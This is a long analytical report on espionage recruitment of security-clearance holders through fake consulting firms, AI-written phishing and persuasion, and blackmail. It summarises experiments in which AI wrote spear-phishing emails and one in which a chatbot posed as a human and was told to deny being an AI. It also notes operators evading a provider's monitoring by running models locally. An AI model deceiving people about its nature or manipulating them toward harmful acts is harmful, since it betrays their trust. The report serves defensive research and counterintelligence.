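A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated and constitutes malicious slander" and called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network. The bulletin does not mention AI, although one of the agencies that issued it featured AI prominently in an announcement a week later.

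### The thirteen consulting sites

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 internet domains that, according to the Justice Department, suspected Chinese agents had used to reach people with security clearances. The sworn affidavit for the seizure warrant dates the first website to November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Most American court cases about recruited service members began before that release, so this is the best-documented recruitment campaign that falls entirely within the period of generative AI.

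The sites were presented as those of consultancies and non-profits with an interest in security, under names such as Rightinfo Consulting, GeoIndopacific and Gulf Peace Foundation. The Washington Times (2026) reports, citing the affidavit, that they were based in Arizona, New York, Germany and Britain. None of those locations would have alarmed an American applicant. Some of the pages stated that their purpose was to recruit current or former US government and military employees to advise unnamed clients.

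Recruitment usually began with a job that the operators posted on a hiring platform such as Upwork, Wellfound or Post Job Free. The postings often linked to one of the websites, which were meant to reassure people who wanted to check the firm. Vernon Reporter's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* quotes the affidavit as naming LinkedIn among the platforms. Job titles included "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant", and one advertisement, according to Lybrand, offered jobs for "Ex-Military Personnel".

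Recruits then received contracts and confidentiality agreements, which the Justice Department says made the companies seem legitimate. A confidentiality agreement may also make a recruit reluctant to describe the work to a security officer. The assignments covered subjects including Iran, relations between China and the United States, and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Lybrand writes that the recruiters pressed throughout for "insider" or "exclusive" information, and the Justice Department says they pressured candidates to supply confidential material in breach of their official duties. The department mentions no threats, and the pressure it describes resembles that of a paying client who wants better material.

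Payments for the reports were "relatively large", according to the affidavit, but the public accounts give no figure. The operators paid from overseas through online accounts in the names of fictitious people, and used cryptocurrency to hide who they were. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) adds that recruits received money through PayPal from foreign bank cards. It also recounts a separate approach, reported by the New York Times in May, in which a man claiming to be a Singaporean business consultant offered $10,000 to a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party for information about the committee's activities. The offer was above the usual range in the Five Eyes bulletin and targeted one carefully chosen person.

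### What AI did for the thirteen sites

Accounts of AI's role in the campaign vary, and the broader claims have less support. In its list of the operators' methods, taken from the affidavit, the Justice Department mentions AI once, for generated photographs. Lybrand, describing the same affidavit, reports AI-generated photographs and videos. Neither says what the videos showed or whether any recruit watched one. FDD says the photographs were headshots of fictitious staff, and that in other cases the operators used real people's pictures without their knowledge.

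Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, spoke more broadly of Chinese services using "AI-generated content" to "trick, recruit, or coerce" clearance holders. Nicholas Eftimiades, the former CIA officer who compiled the database of Chinese espionage cases, told The Star that the websites themselves were AI-generated, so that China could produce tens of thousands with little effort. The Justice Department's announcement does not support this claim, though he may well be right, since AI tools can build a plausible consultancy site in minutes. Eftimiades also attributes the effort to the Ministry of State Security, while the Five Eyes bulletin concerns military intelligence. The Justice Department refers only to China's intelligence services and has not said whether these 13 sites were part of the campaign in the bulletin.

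The operators relied on theft as much as on AI. They used the stolen identities of real people, and Lybrand reports that they copied text and photographs from genuine companies overseas. Theft and AI were nearly interchangeable for their purposes. A stolen identity has a history that an applicant can look up but also an owner who may notice and complain, while a generated face has neither.

The operators also took little care over the result. One site used the names of characters from the 2004 comedy film *Anchorman*. Lybrand says the names, including that of the newsreader Ron Burgundy, appeared on testimonials, while FDD says they were listed as the company's staff. The reason for the lapse is unclear. The names may have come from a website template, a careless contractor, or a program asked to fill a page with people. But the fake employer could go on advertising with a flaw that anyone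 who had seen the film might have caught, so more polished text would have been a modest improvement to something that already worked.

It is uncertain how well the campaign worked. The affidavit lists seven unnamed recruits over about two and a half years. There may have been others, because investigators asking for a warrant need only show enough to justify it. If there were only seven, that is few for 13 websites and many advertisements, though the operators may have been content with one or two good sources. Lybrand reports that it is unclear whether any classified material changed hands. Nobody has published how many people applied, so the conversion rate from applicant to recruit cannot be calculated.

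No court has tested the attribution to China, and a trial seems unlikely because the site operators were all overseas and the authorities named none of them. According to Lybrand, the FBI believes that the operators acted "wittingly or unwittingly" on behalf of the Chinese government, so some may have been contractors who did not know who their client was. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, though the Justice Department does not say to whom they denied it. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation in the same words that the foreign ministry had used about the bulletin. The alleged offences are conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and international money laundering.

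Several facts nevertheless favour the FBI's view. The reports covered subjects of interest to Beijing, the recruiters wanted inside information from people with clearances, and someone disguised where the money came from. A legitimate research firm with an unusual client would have had little reason to pay through fictitious people. Ordinary crime could explain any one of these facts, but fraudsters usually take money from job applicants, and these operators paid them.

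### Hackers posing as recruiters

Hacking groups also pose as recruiters, but they may need the target only to open one file, rather than to cooperate repeatedly as a paid spy would. North Korean groups, including UNC2970, have used this lure for years.

Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of the company's February 2026 findings, describes a tactic closer to human recruitment. Attackers used language models for "rapport-building" phishing, holding a realistic conversation over several messages and sending malicious software only after winning some trust. This automates part of an officer's work in the development step, though the target is asked for much less than betraying secrets.

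Google Threat Intelligence Group published a new edition of its *AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, on 16 November 2026. It opens by describing attackers who have moved beyond simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together without a person directing each step. Its findings include Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through computer networks, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

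This evidence is newer than anything in the seizure papers, and it shows false recruiters working for two governments using AI. But they were again hackers trying to break into computers, so the findings are evidence about the first message, not about whether a machine could keep up a paid relationship with a source for a year.

### Grading the evidence

The table sets out each reported use of AI and the evidence for it.

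| What AI is said to have done | Campaign | Source of the evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a profile photograph | Katie Jones, 2019 | Experts who examined the image | Probable, operator unknown |
| Made photographs of invented people | 13 seized sites | FBI affidavit | Strong, but no trial has tested it |
| Made videos | 13 seized sites | Lybrand's account of the affidavit | Fairly strong, use unknown |
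| Built the websites | 13 seized sites | Eftimiades, in The Star | One expert's opinion |
| Drafted recruitment emails | Nimbus Hub | OpenAI's view of its own accounts | Strong, but sending unconfirmed |
| Swapped faces on live calls | Nimbus Hub | OpenAI's view of its own accounts | One request for help, no known use |
| Helped hackers impersonate recruiters | Chinese and North Korean groups | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Good for hacking, not for recruiting sources |
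| Ranked applicants' CVs | Five Eyes bulletin | None, since the bulletin does not mention AI | Possible but undocumented |
| Recruited a clearance holder without a human recruiter | None | None | Undocumented |

The well-supported uses of AI are generating images and drafting messages. Both tasks were already easy, since recruiters could steal photographs and reuse stock messages. The more labor-intensive work of reading a recruit's reports, judging their value and deciding how hard to push appears in the public record as done by people, partly because investigators can seldom tell whether a model was involved. On a seized phone, a message written by a model looks the same as one typed by an officer.

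Criminals have already automated more than any spy service is known to have. OpenAI's February publication also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who had clicked on an advertisement and sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where they received both human and automated replies. Staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for ever larger payments. The scammers' records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, although OpenAI could not verify the figures. An intelligence service could copy this arrangement, but its targets would have more reason to be suspicious, and it would have to check the information they gave, which the scammers did not need to do.

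OpenAI also found that the success of scams and influence operations seemed to depend less on AI-written content than on the reach of the accounts that posted it and the use of paid advertising. If the same is true of fake employers, a recruiter gains more from a hiring platform that shows an advertisement to the right veterans than from a better-written advertisement.

In another case in the same publication, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later used ChatGPT to edit reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described operators running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own equipment, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

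Proving that AI had recruited a clearance holder would require records of both the messages a model produced and who received them. OpenAI had the drafts for Nimbus Hub but could not tell whether anyone read them. The FBI found seven people who had worked for the fake consultancies, but the public accounts of its affidavit do not show who wrote to them or whether AI was used.

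## How well AI-written messages win trust: the experiments

Researchers can choose whether a person or a program writes a message and count how many people ignore it, which investigators of real campaigns cannot do. But researchers can only test harmless requests.

### One email

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a link or give up a password. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to the recipient, is the best-studied tactic similar to a fake recruiter's first approach.

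An early study drew wide attention because its AI-written phishing emails did as well as those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, offering $5 and telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups and counted who clicked on the link. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary scam emails, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had improved. The AI's background research was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and wrong in 4 percent.

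With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The comparison with the experts is also weak evidence about personalisation. The AI wrote each person a different email, while the experts sent their whole group the same invitation to a research project that would suit any student or academic. The invitation did just as well. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report the same click rates and estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. That gain comes from lower costs, since the AI's emails did no better than the experts' invitation.

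A much larger trial was less favourable to AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested all 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany whose addresses the researchers had, as part of the university's regular security training. Employees knew that test emails were coming but not when. Starting with only an email address, small models running on the researchers' own computers searched the web for each person, summarised what they found and wrote an email. The models found usable information on about half the staff.

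Ten percent of the 3,310 people who were due to receive a personalised AI email clicked on it, compared with 3.7 percent for generic emails written by AI and 4.1 percent for generic emails written by people. A security researcher got the best results by spending five minutes reading about each of 100 employees and two minutes writing to each one. Of the 99 who received those emails, 24 clicked.

The AI emails cost about three cents each. If both click rates held for 1,000 people, the researcher would get about 240 clicks for 117 hours of work, and the AI would get 100 clicks for $30. A foreign intelligence service with one valuable target would do better to have an officer write the message, but a service interested in thousands of minor targets could only afford to use the AI. So at this first step, the trial supports the claim that cheap labour makes it affordable to target lower-ranking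 staff.

The headline figures probably overstate how much personalisation helped. The models had found nothing about most of the people who received generic emails, and these people may differ from colleagues with a public profile. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information found | Personalised AI email | Generic AI email | Generic email by a person |
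|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| The most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people about whom some information was public, generic emails got about 6 percent to click. Personalisation therefore less than doubled the rate, although the researchers reported a nearly threefold gain. Each generic figure in the lower three rows is based on only about 100 emails, so the differences between them mean little.

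Personalisation added almost nothing for the people with the longest public profiles. Czybik and colleagues think the models diluted the useful details when there was more material to summarise. People with long profiles may also be used to unsolicited invitations. A better model might dilute the details less, and the small models in this trial were already well behind the best available. The human researcher's result suggests the models had room to improve, since the researcher worked from the same kind of information.

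### Which details convince people

Click rates don't show why people believed a message. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 working Americans for their employer, job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote each participant eight phishing emails containing increasing amounts of this information. The participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

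The average rating rose from 56.6 for emails that mentioned only the employer to 64.3 for those that also mentioned the colleague and the project. The share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9 to 43.0 percent, but the only clear difference in this share was between the most and least detailed emails. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do at work, so the comparison between levels of detail is more informative than the percentages themselves.

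Wrong details counted against the emails. A third of the comments about personal details were negative, usually because the email had misjudged the participant's job. One participant, for example, was asked for lesson plans but did not write any. A recruiter who relied on an unchecked AI-compiled file, with errors like those Chen and colleagues found, would sometimes reveal the deception in the first paragraph.

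The most detailed emails also reduced reporting. Among answers in which people would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37 to 28 percent, and the share who would only delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. If that pattern held in real workplaces, counterintelligence would be less likely to learn of a well-informed approach even when it failed.

A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked 70 people to rate emails that AI had written from public social media data. On average, they found these emails less suspicious than both real spear-phishing emails and harmless ones.

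### One conversation

After the first message, a recruiter has to hold a conversation, and the evidence for AI is stronger at this stage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

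AI shifted opinions more than any group of people did. It shifted them 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The researchers then tested whether AI was also better at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

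The AI beat the debaters by supplying more factual claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. A program posing as a consultant would have to write like a person, so it would lose its advantage over a champion debater. But most intelligence officers are not champion debaters, and many work in a foreign language. Even the restricted AI was about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public.

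The effects also faded. At a follow-up a median of ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less in a long relationship than in a single approach, because a recruiter who stays in touch can repeat the persuasion.

### A week of conversation

The trial closest to the slow middle of the recruitment cycle is from research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer poses as a friend or lover and spends weeks gaining someone's trust before steering them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. The acquaintances followed similar plans based on real scammers' instructions, but kept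 the conversation friendly rather than romantic. The volunteers did not know that one of the acquaintances was an AI program. The researchers had set it up to text like a person and told it to deny being an AI.

Thirty-two people began the main study and 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on perceived reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener".

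On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, ten (46 percent) installed the AI's app and four (18 percent) installed the human's. By the standard exact test for paired choices, this difference would be statistically significant only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other.

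The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that experienced scammers would probably do better, and so would a trained intelligence officer. The trial shows that a program can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and that people may prefer it to an amateur. It did not test the AI against a professional or over a year.

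Some volunteers suspected their partner was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. When it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, they accepted an ordinary excuse. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It may also mean that there were signs nobody had a reason to look for. If so, a well-timed warning could help a clearance holder more than the trial's results suggest.

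### What scammers automate

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent only made first contact and built trust, which is scripted, text-based work. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day to polish their language, translate, or draft replies based on the chat.

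None of them described a scam in which AI built the trust without human help. Insiders said the obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a commercial model. Intelligence services have no such labour, and officers who write good English and can discuss defence policy are scarce and expensive, so a service has more reason to automate than a scam compound does.

Even in the scam operations where AI had spread furthest, senior staff took over to ask for money, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Spy recruiters have divided the job in the same way, as when Kevin Mallory's first contact passed him on to a probable intelligence officer. If intelligence services follow the scammers' example, AI would handle most of the conversation before that point, and an officer would still ask for the secrets.

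The Cambodian scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, which used a chatbot receptionist and staff writing through ChatGPT, was further along this path than most. The operators aimed their advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and set him a series of tasks, each costing more than the last. The operators also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and how much more they expected to get out of him. An officer running many sources at once would need similar records.

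Those advertisements, which OpenAI saw as a key driver of engagement, handled a step that Gressel and colleagues' trial skipped, since its volunteers had agreed in advance to talk every day. In a real operation, most strangers never start a conversation, and the advertisements found the men who were willing to. OpenAI knew of no replies to the Nimbus Hub emails, whose intended recipients had not asked for work. This is weak evidence that advertisements work better than unsolicited emails, since the operators may never have sent the emails, but it fits the move by fake employers towards advertising jobs.

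### From a click to a secret

These trials measure only the early part of what a recruiter needs. A click takes a second, and people sometimes click out of curiosity. Installing a free app takes a minute and can be undone. Nobody in the trials risked a career or a prison sentence, and no ethics board would let researchers ask volunteers to break the law.

The chance p that an approach produces a working source can be broken into steps:

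p = a × b × c,

where a is the share of people who answer, b is the share of those who accept paid work, and c is the share of those who then knowingly hand over protected material. These shares are conversion rates. The email trials are about something like a, the week-long trial is loosely about b, and no experiment has measured c.

Raising a two and a half times with AI would raise p by the same factor only if the other rates stayed the same, which they probably wouldn't. Suppose 10,000 ordinary messages bring 400 answers, 80 of those people accept work, and two of them hand over secrets. Better messages bring 1,000 answers. The extra 600 people answered only because the messages were better, so they may be less interested. If they are half as likely to accept work and, having accepted, half as likely to hand over secrets, they add 60 workers and 0.75 of a source. The service ends up with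 2.75 sources instead of two, a gain of about 40 percent, rather than the 150 percent one would estimate from click rates alone. These numbers are invented, but the same effect would shrink any gain that comes from persuading reluctant people to reply.

Experiments on persuasion give two more reasons for caution. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a pair of experiments with 14,779 people, found that AI could get them to sign real petitions and give money. But AI's effect on people's opinions about an issue was unrelated to its effect on their behaviour, so high trust scores after a week of chatting may not predict what somebody would do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model changed beliefs and behaviour,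 but the results differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries, so findings from a university in India can't be assumed to apply to a missile unit.

Clearance holders also have training that most volunteers lack, but relying on it too much would be unwise. The Braunschweig employees had regular phishing training and a warning a week or more before the emails, and a tenth of those who got the personalised AI version still clicked. Training also didn't stop Korbein Schultz from selling documents.

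Training also tends to teach people to look for warning signs that a consulting offer lacks. In Francia and colleagues' survey, three quarters of the comments about the request in an email were negative, and requests for passwords and sensitive documents caused the most alarm. Nearly all the comments about the channel were negative, because people expected such requests through an internal system or by phone. But three quarters of the comments about rewards and favours were positive. Someone who offers to pay for writing about Taiwan's defence promises a reward, doesn't ask for a password, and makes contact on a site where people expect job offers.

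Software has the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. One filter caught nearly all the tax scams in a comparison set, but none of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations, because the messages were friendly and asked for nothing. A university spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 test emails in Czybik and colleagues' study. Heiding and colleagues got better results by asking a language model directly whether emails were suspicious. It caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones, but there were only 18. A filter that flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of passing that test, and it would flag many emails from honest recruiters.

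The strongest reason to take the experiments seriously is that the consulting ruse also starts with a small request. The first paper Schultz wrote for his client looked harmless, and writing it was no bigger a step than some of the things volunteers did in these trials. The client's later requests grew gradually. The Cambodian scammers also raised their demands gradually, but their victims believed they would get their money back, whereas a soldier asked for a classified document knows what he is being asked to do. No trial has tested whether people who agree to small requests from an AI go on to agree to larger ones.

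Trust may also matter less at the later steps than the scam research implies, since several recruits in the court record continued after guessing who they were dealing with. It could matter much more for people who don't realise the client is a spy, and for those who are rewarded with attention, as David Slater apparently was.

A defence ministry could measure some of what is missing. The Braunschweig trial worked because the university was already sending its staff fake phishing emails as training. A ministry could send its cleared staff fake consulting offers, some written by people and some by AI, and count how many answered, how many agreed to write a first paper, and how many reported the approach. The exercise would have to stop before anyone was asked for a secret, so it could not measure c. But it would test the people recruiters want instead of students and university employees,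 and the reporting rate would be useful whatever the other results were.

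## From payment to pressure: coercion and blackmail

A recruit who enjoys the money and the attention may still refuse to hand over a secret, and a recruiter can then try threats. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study, but a foreign service can also use it on someone who began for money and wants to stop. Sometimes the threat is to expose payments the person accepted for harmless-looking work. In other cases the service has leverage from the beginning, such as intimate pictures, proof of an affair, a debt or power over relatives.

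### When the payments become the threat

A recent Israeli indictment alleges one such case. According to Ynetnews' *Spy suspect sought swingers, found Iranian agents instead*, Roy Mizrahi, a 25-year-old civilian, posted in a swingers' group on Telegram. Someone claiming to be from "the Iranian agency" messaged him privately and offered good money for simple tasks. He earned 120 shekels (about $34) for photographing a street sign and 400 for photographing a parking lot. Later he agreed to install surveillance cameras. When he refused to move one as instructed, his handler sent him a photograph of Mizrahi's face and threatened to hand him over to the Israeli authorities, and Mizrahi complied.

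Mizrahi's work for the handler was itself a secret that could be used against him, so the handler didn't need to know anything about his private life. Each task Mizrahi finished gave him more to lose. The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran* reports that Israel charged dozens of people with spying for Iran over two years. Many allegedly began with small jobs such as spraying graffiti and moved on to gathering intelligence or plotting assassinations.

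But fear doesn't seem to have been what kept Mizrahi working. After contact with his first handler ended, he looked for another Iranian agent, found one, and was paid 4,000 shekels to carry a bag that he suspected held explosives. Two conscripts who worked as Israeli air force technicians allegedly did much the same. After their handler broke off contact because he suspected that one of them was a policeman, they searched online for other Iranian agents, according to Ynetnews. Its account of their indictment includes demands and an ultimatum about which task to do next, but no threat to expose them.

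Money also made threats unnecessary in an older American case. In late 1957 a Soviet agent in London approached Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk he knew to be heavily in debt, and paid him £250 for a Navy identity card. The Soviets could have used the card to blackmail him, but the account of his recruitment in *United States v. Drummond* (Second Circuit, 1965) mentions no threat. Drummond sold documents for five years, received $24,000, and several times turned up uninvited at Soviet offices, where his contacts told him off for recklessness.

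Court papers record explicit threats but are likely to miss those left unstated. Drummond, for example, must have known what the Soviets could do with the identity card.

### When the service already holds a secret

Irvin Scarbeck managed general services at the US embassy in Warsaw. *Irvin C. Scarbeck, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1962), a D.C. Circuit appeal ruling, describes his case largely from his own statements. One night in December 1960, several men walked in on Scarbeck and his Polish lover, Urszula Discher, and photographed them in bed. Two others then told him that she would go to prison, the embassy would have to hear about the affair, and his career would be over. They said they might be able to prevent this if he brought them information.

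Scarbeck answered that he would never give them anything that endangered the United States, but he agreed to meet them again. He first brought unclassified papers, and five or six weeks later he brought a secret despatch written by the ambassador. Korbein Schultz's client took about as long to ask for classified material. Scarbeck refused several offers of money and accepted only 1,600 German marks, which he called a loan, to support Discher after she left for Germany. The trial judge sentenced him to three consecutive ten-year terms.

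Russian military intelligence (the GRU) used one hold after another on Deniss Metsavas, an Estonian artillery officer. Defense One's *The Making of a Russian Spy* (2019) is based on two days of interviews with him in custody, while Estonian security officers listened. In 2007 Metsavas spent a night with a woman he had met in a club in Smolensk, Russia. Two men who said they were police then showed him a video of him and the woman in bed, and her statement accusing him of rape. He signed a promise to cooperate and went home.

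A year later a man approached him in Tallinn and reminded him of the promise. At his first meeting with his handler, Metsavas accepted a small sum for "expenses". In 2013 he tried to stop, and the handler told him that the GRU had also recruited his father, who was living in Russia and needed money for his wife's medical treatment. The father later carried his son's stolen documents to St Petersburg. When Metsavas learned in 2015 that he was going to have a child, he felt he could no longer turn himself in. Estonian officers arrested him in 2018, and a court sentenced him to fifteen and a half years in prison and his father to six.

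Metsavas had already been sentenced when he gave this account, so he had little to gain from exaggerating the pressure. Other defendants have had more reason to exaggerate. In South Korea, a civilian team leader in military intelligence, surnamed Cheon, sold secrets that included the names of undercover agents. Chinese officials had detained him at Yanji airport in 2017, and he said he had agreed to work for them in exchange for his family's safety, according to the Korea Daily's *Official accused of leaking info on secret agents confesses*. The Asia Business Daily's *Military Intelligence Civilian Employee Who Leaked Secret Agent List Sentenced* reports that the military court found no evidence of threats and thought the claim hard to believe. Cheon had asked his Chinese contact for money about 40 times and received 162 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily. In January 2026 the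 Supreme Court upheld his 20-year sentence. The detention was real, though, so he may have started spying under pressure and continued out of greed.

The motives of Peter Debbins, a former US special forces officer, are also in dispute. He was sentenced to 188 months in prison for conspiring with Russian intelligence between 1996 and 2011, according to the Justice Department's *Former Army Green Beret Sentenced for Russian Espionage Conspiracy*. Prosecutors called his reasons mainly ideological and said he thought of himself as a "loyal son" of Russia, according to Stars and Stripes' *Prosecutors recommend 17-year sentence for former Green Beret convicted of spying*. His lawyer told the court that Russian agents had threatened to reveal his attraction to men, the Associated Press reported. In a letter to the judge described by Task & Purpose, Debbins said he believed the Russians knew and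 he feared what they would do, a fear that can make someone feel blackmailed before anyone has made a threat.

### Sexual extortion of service members

Criminals put the same kind of pressure on soldiers for money. In sexual extortion, or "sextortion", they obtain or fake intimate pictures of a victim and threaten to publish them. In 2019 the U.S. Army's *Army CID warns of internet sextortion scams* counted more than 450 known victims across the armed services, who had lost over $560,000, or roughly $1,200 each. The count is now old and excludes victims who did not report.

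More recent numbers cover civilians as well. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists 48,223 complaints of extortion in 2023, 86,415 in 2024 and 89,129 in 2025. Reported losses fell from $143 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2025. The category includes every kind of online extortion, and the figures don't separate out complaints that were sexual or involved AI. The steep rise in 2024 is consistent with the spread of image generators, but complaints barely rose in 2025, when the generators were better.

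In *Sextortion targeting DAF's youngest members, AFOSI warns*, Brading (2025) reported that many of the victims seen by Air Force investigators were 18 or 19 years old and still in technical training. Special Agent Michael Maddox said that a flirtatious message could turn into blackmail within hours, and that extortionists often used fake profiles, doctored photographs and even AI-generated deepfakes. Some airmen had paid thousands of dollars, often money they didn't have, and then faced further demands. Extortion can therefore leave a young airman in the kind of money trouble that espionage recruiters look for, even if the extortionist has no interest in secrets.

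The U.S. Army's *Army CID warns Soldiers to beware of 'sextortion' scams* lists sensitive military information and access to Army systems among the things extortionists may demand in addition to money. Neither the Army's count of victims nor the FBI's figures separate these demands from demands for cash, so the frequency of such demands is unknown.

### The partly faked video of a diplomat

AI tools can fabricate a picture or video of an affair that never took place, or a recording of a person saying something they never said. The court records and official statements on these espionage cases do not describe any compromising material made with AI. The FBI mentioned coercion with AI when it seized the 13 fake consultancy sites, but the Justice Department's list of the operators' methods does not include fabricated evidence against a recruit.

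The closest documented case predates these tools. In August 2009 a Russian website published a video of Brendan Kyle Hatcher, a married American diplomat in Moscow who dealt with religious and human rights groups. ABC News' *U.S. Protests Russian 'Sex Tape' Used to Smear American Diplomat* (2009) reports that American officials blamed the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and said the video appeared after Hatcher rejected a blackmail attempt. The video opened with genuine footage of him walking in Moscow years earlier, then showed him alone in a lit hotel room. The lights went out, and an unidentifiable man and woman appeared on the bed.

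Hatcher denied that he was the man on the tape. State Department officials watched it, concluded that it was a fake and saw no need for a forensic examination. The ambassador protested to the Russian foreign ministry and kept Hatcher in his job.

### Would fakes make blackmail easier?

Fabrication would remove the need for a real secret. Polish and Russian officers needed Scarbeck and Metsavas within physical reach, with a woman, a room and a camera. A service with a convincing fake could threaten someone who had never travelled and had done nothing wrong. Metsavas's case shows only that a false accusation can work alongside a real video. He concluded at the police station that the rape accusation was a set-up, but gave in because he thought even a hint of criminality could ruin his career.

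As fakes become common, people also have better grounds for disbelieving them, and Hatcher's embassy disbelieved one long before generative AI. David Majors, a former FBI counterintelligence agent, told ABC News that a fake tape could damage Hatcher's work but could not have been used to recruit him. The same doubt would help people with something to hide, who could call real pictures fake. But Hatcher's case is thin evidence, since he was one diplomat with a supportive ambassador. A month before the Hatcher video, the same website published one that allegedly showed a British diplomat, James Hudson, with two prostitutes. Hudson made no public denial and resigned within days.

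The argument about denial also leaves out part of the harm. Let q be the chance that the people who matter to the target would believe the material, L the loss if they did, and S the distress of having it published even if nobody believed it. The expected cost of refusing is then

q × L + S.

Suppose L is 100 and S is 10, in arbitrary units, and q is 0.9. The harm from refusing is then 100. If fakes become so common that q falls to 0.3, the harm falls to 40. Some harm remains because a nineteen-year-old may dread the circulation of a faked intimate picture even if all his friends know it is fake. An employer can also reduce L by making it clear that victims will keep their careers. If L falls to 20 while q stays at 0.3, the harm falls to 16.

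Fakes might still be dangerous because the threat would have to work only once. A person who hands over a first document to suppress a false picture gives the blackmailer a true secret, which the person can't deny. Scarbeck's visitors began with less serious material than they could have exposed two months later.

Another objection is that people who spy out of fear make bad sources and tend to report the approach. The historical cases are mixed. Case summaries that the US Naval Investigative Service published in the late 1980s describe Roy Rhodes, an Army sergeant at the Moscow embassy who woke up beside a Soviet woman after a drinking party in the early 1950s. He agreed to cooperate when she and two men came back two weeks later, then broke off contact as soon as he returned to the United States. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard whose Soviet lover had introduced him to a KGB officer, turned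 himself in at the Vienna embassy in 1986. But Metsavas worked for the GRU for about ten years, and Scarbeck confessed only after coming under suspicion. A threat reported on the first day rarely leads to a trial, so court records understate how often people report.

Many services are said to prefer willing sources, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Treason 101*, a summary of American espionage data, says that "recruitment by coercion was rare". This could be because services avoided threats, or because Americans were hard to threaten or usually refused. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who covers the security services, told ABC News that Moscow had once used sexual entrapment mainly to recruit diplomats and now used it to get rid of them. A service that only wants a diplomat gone doesn't need a reliable source, so faked compromising material may be enough.

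### Fear for the clearance

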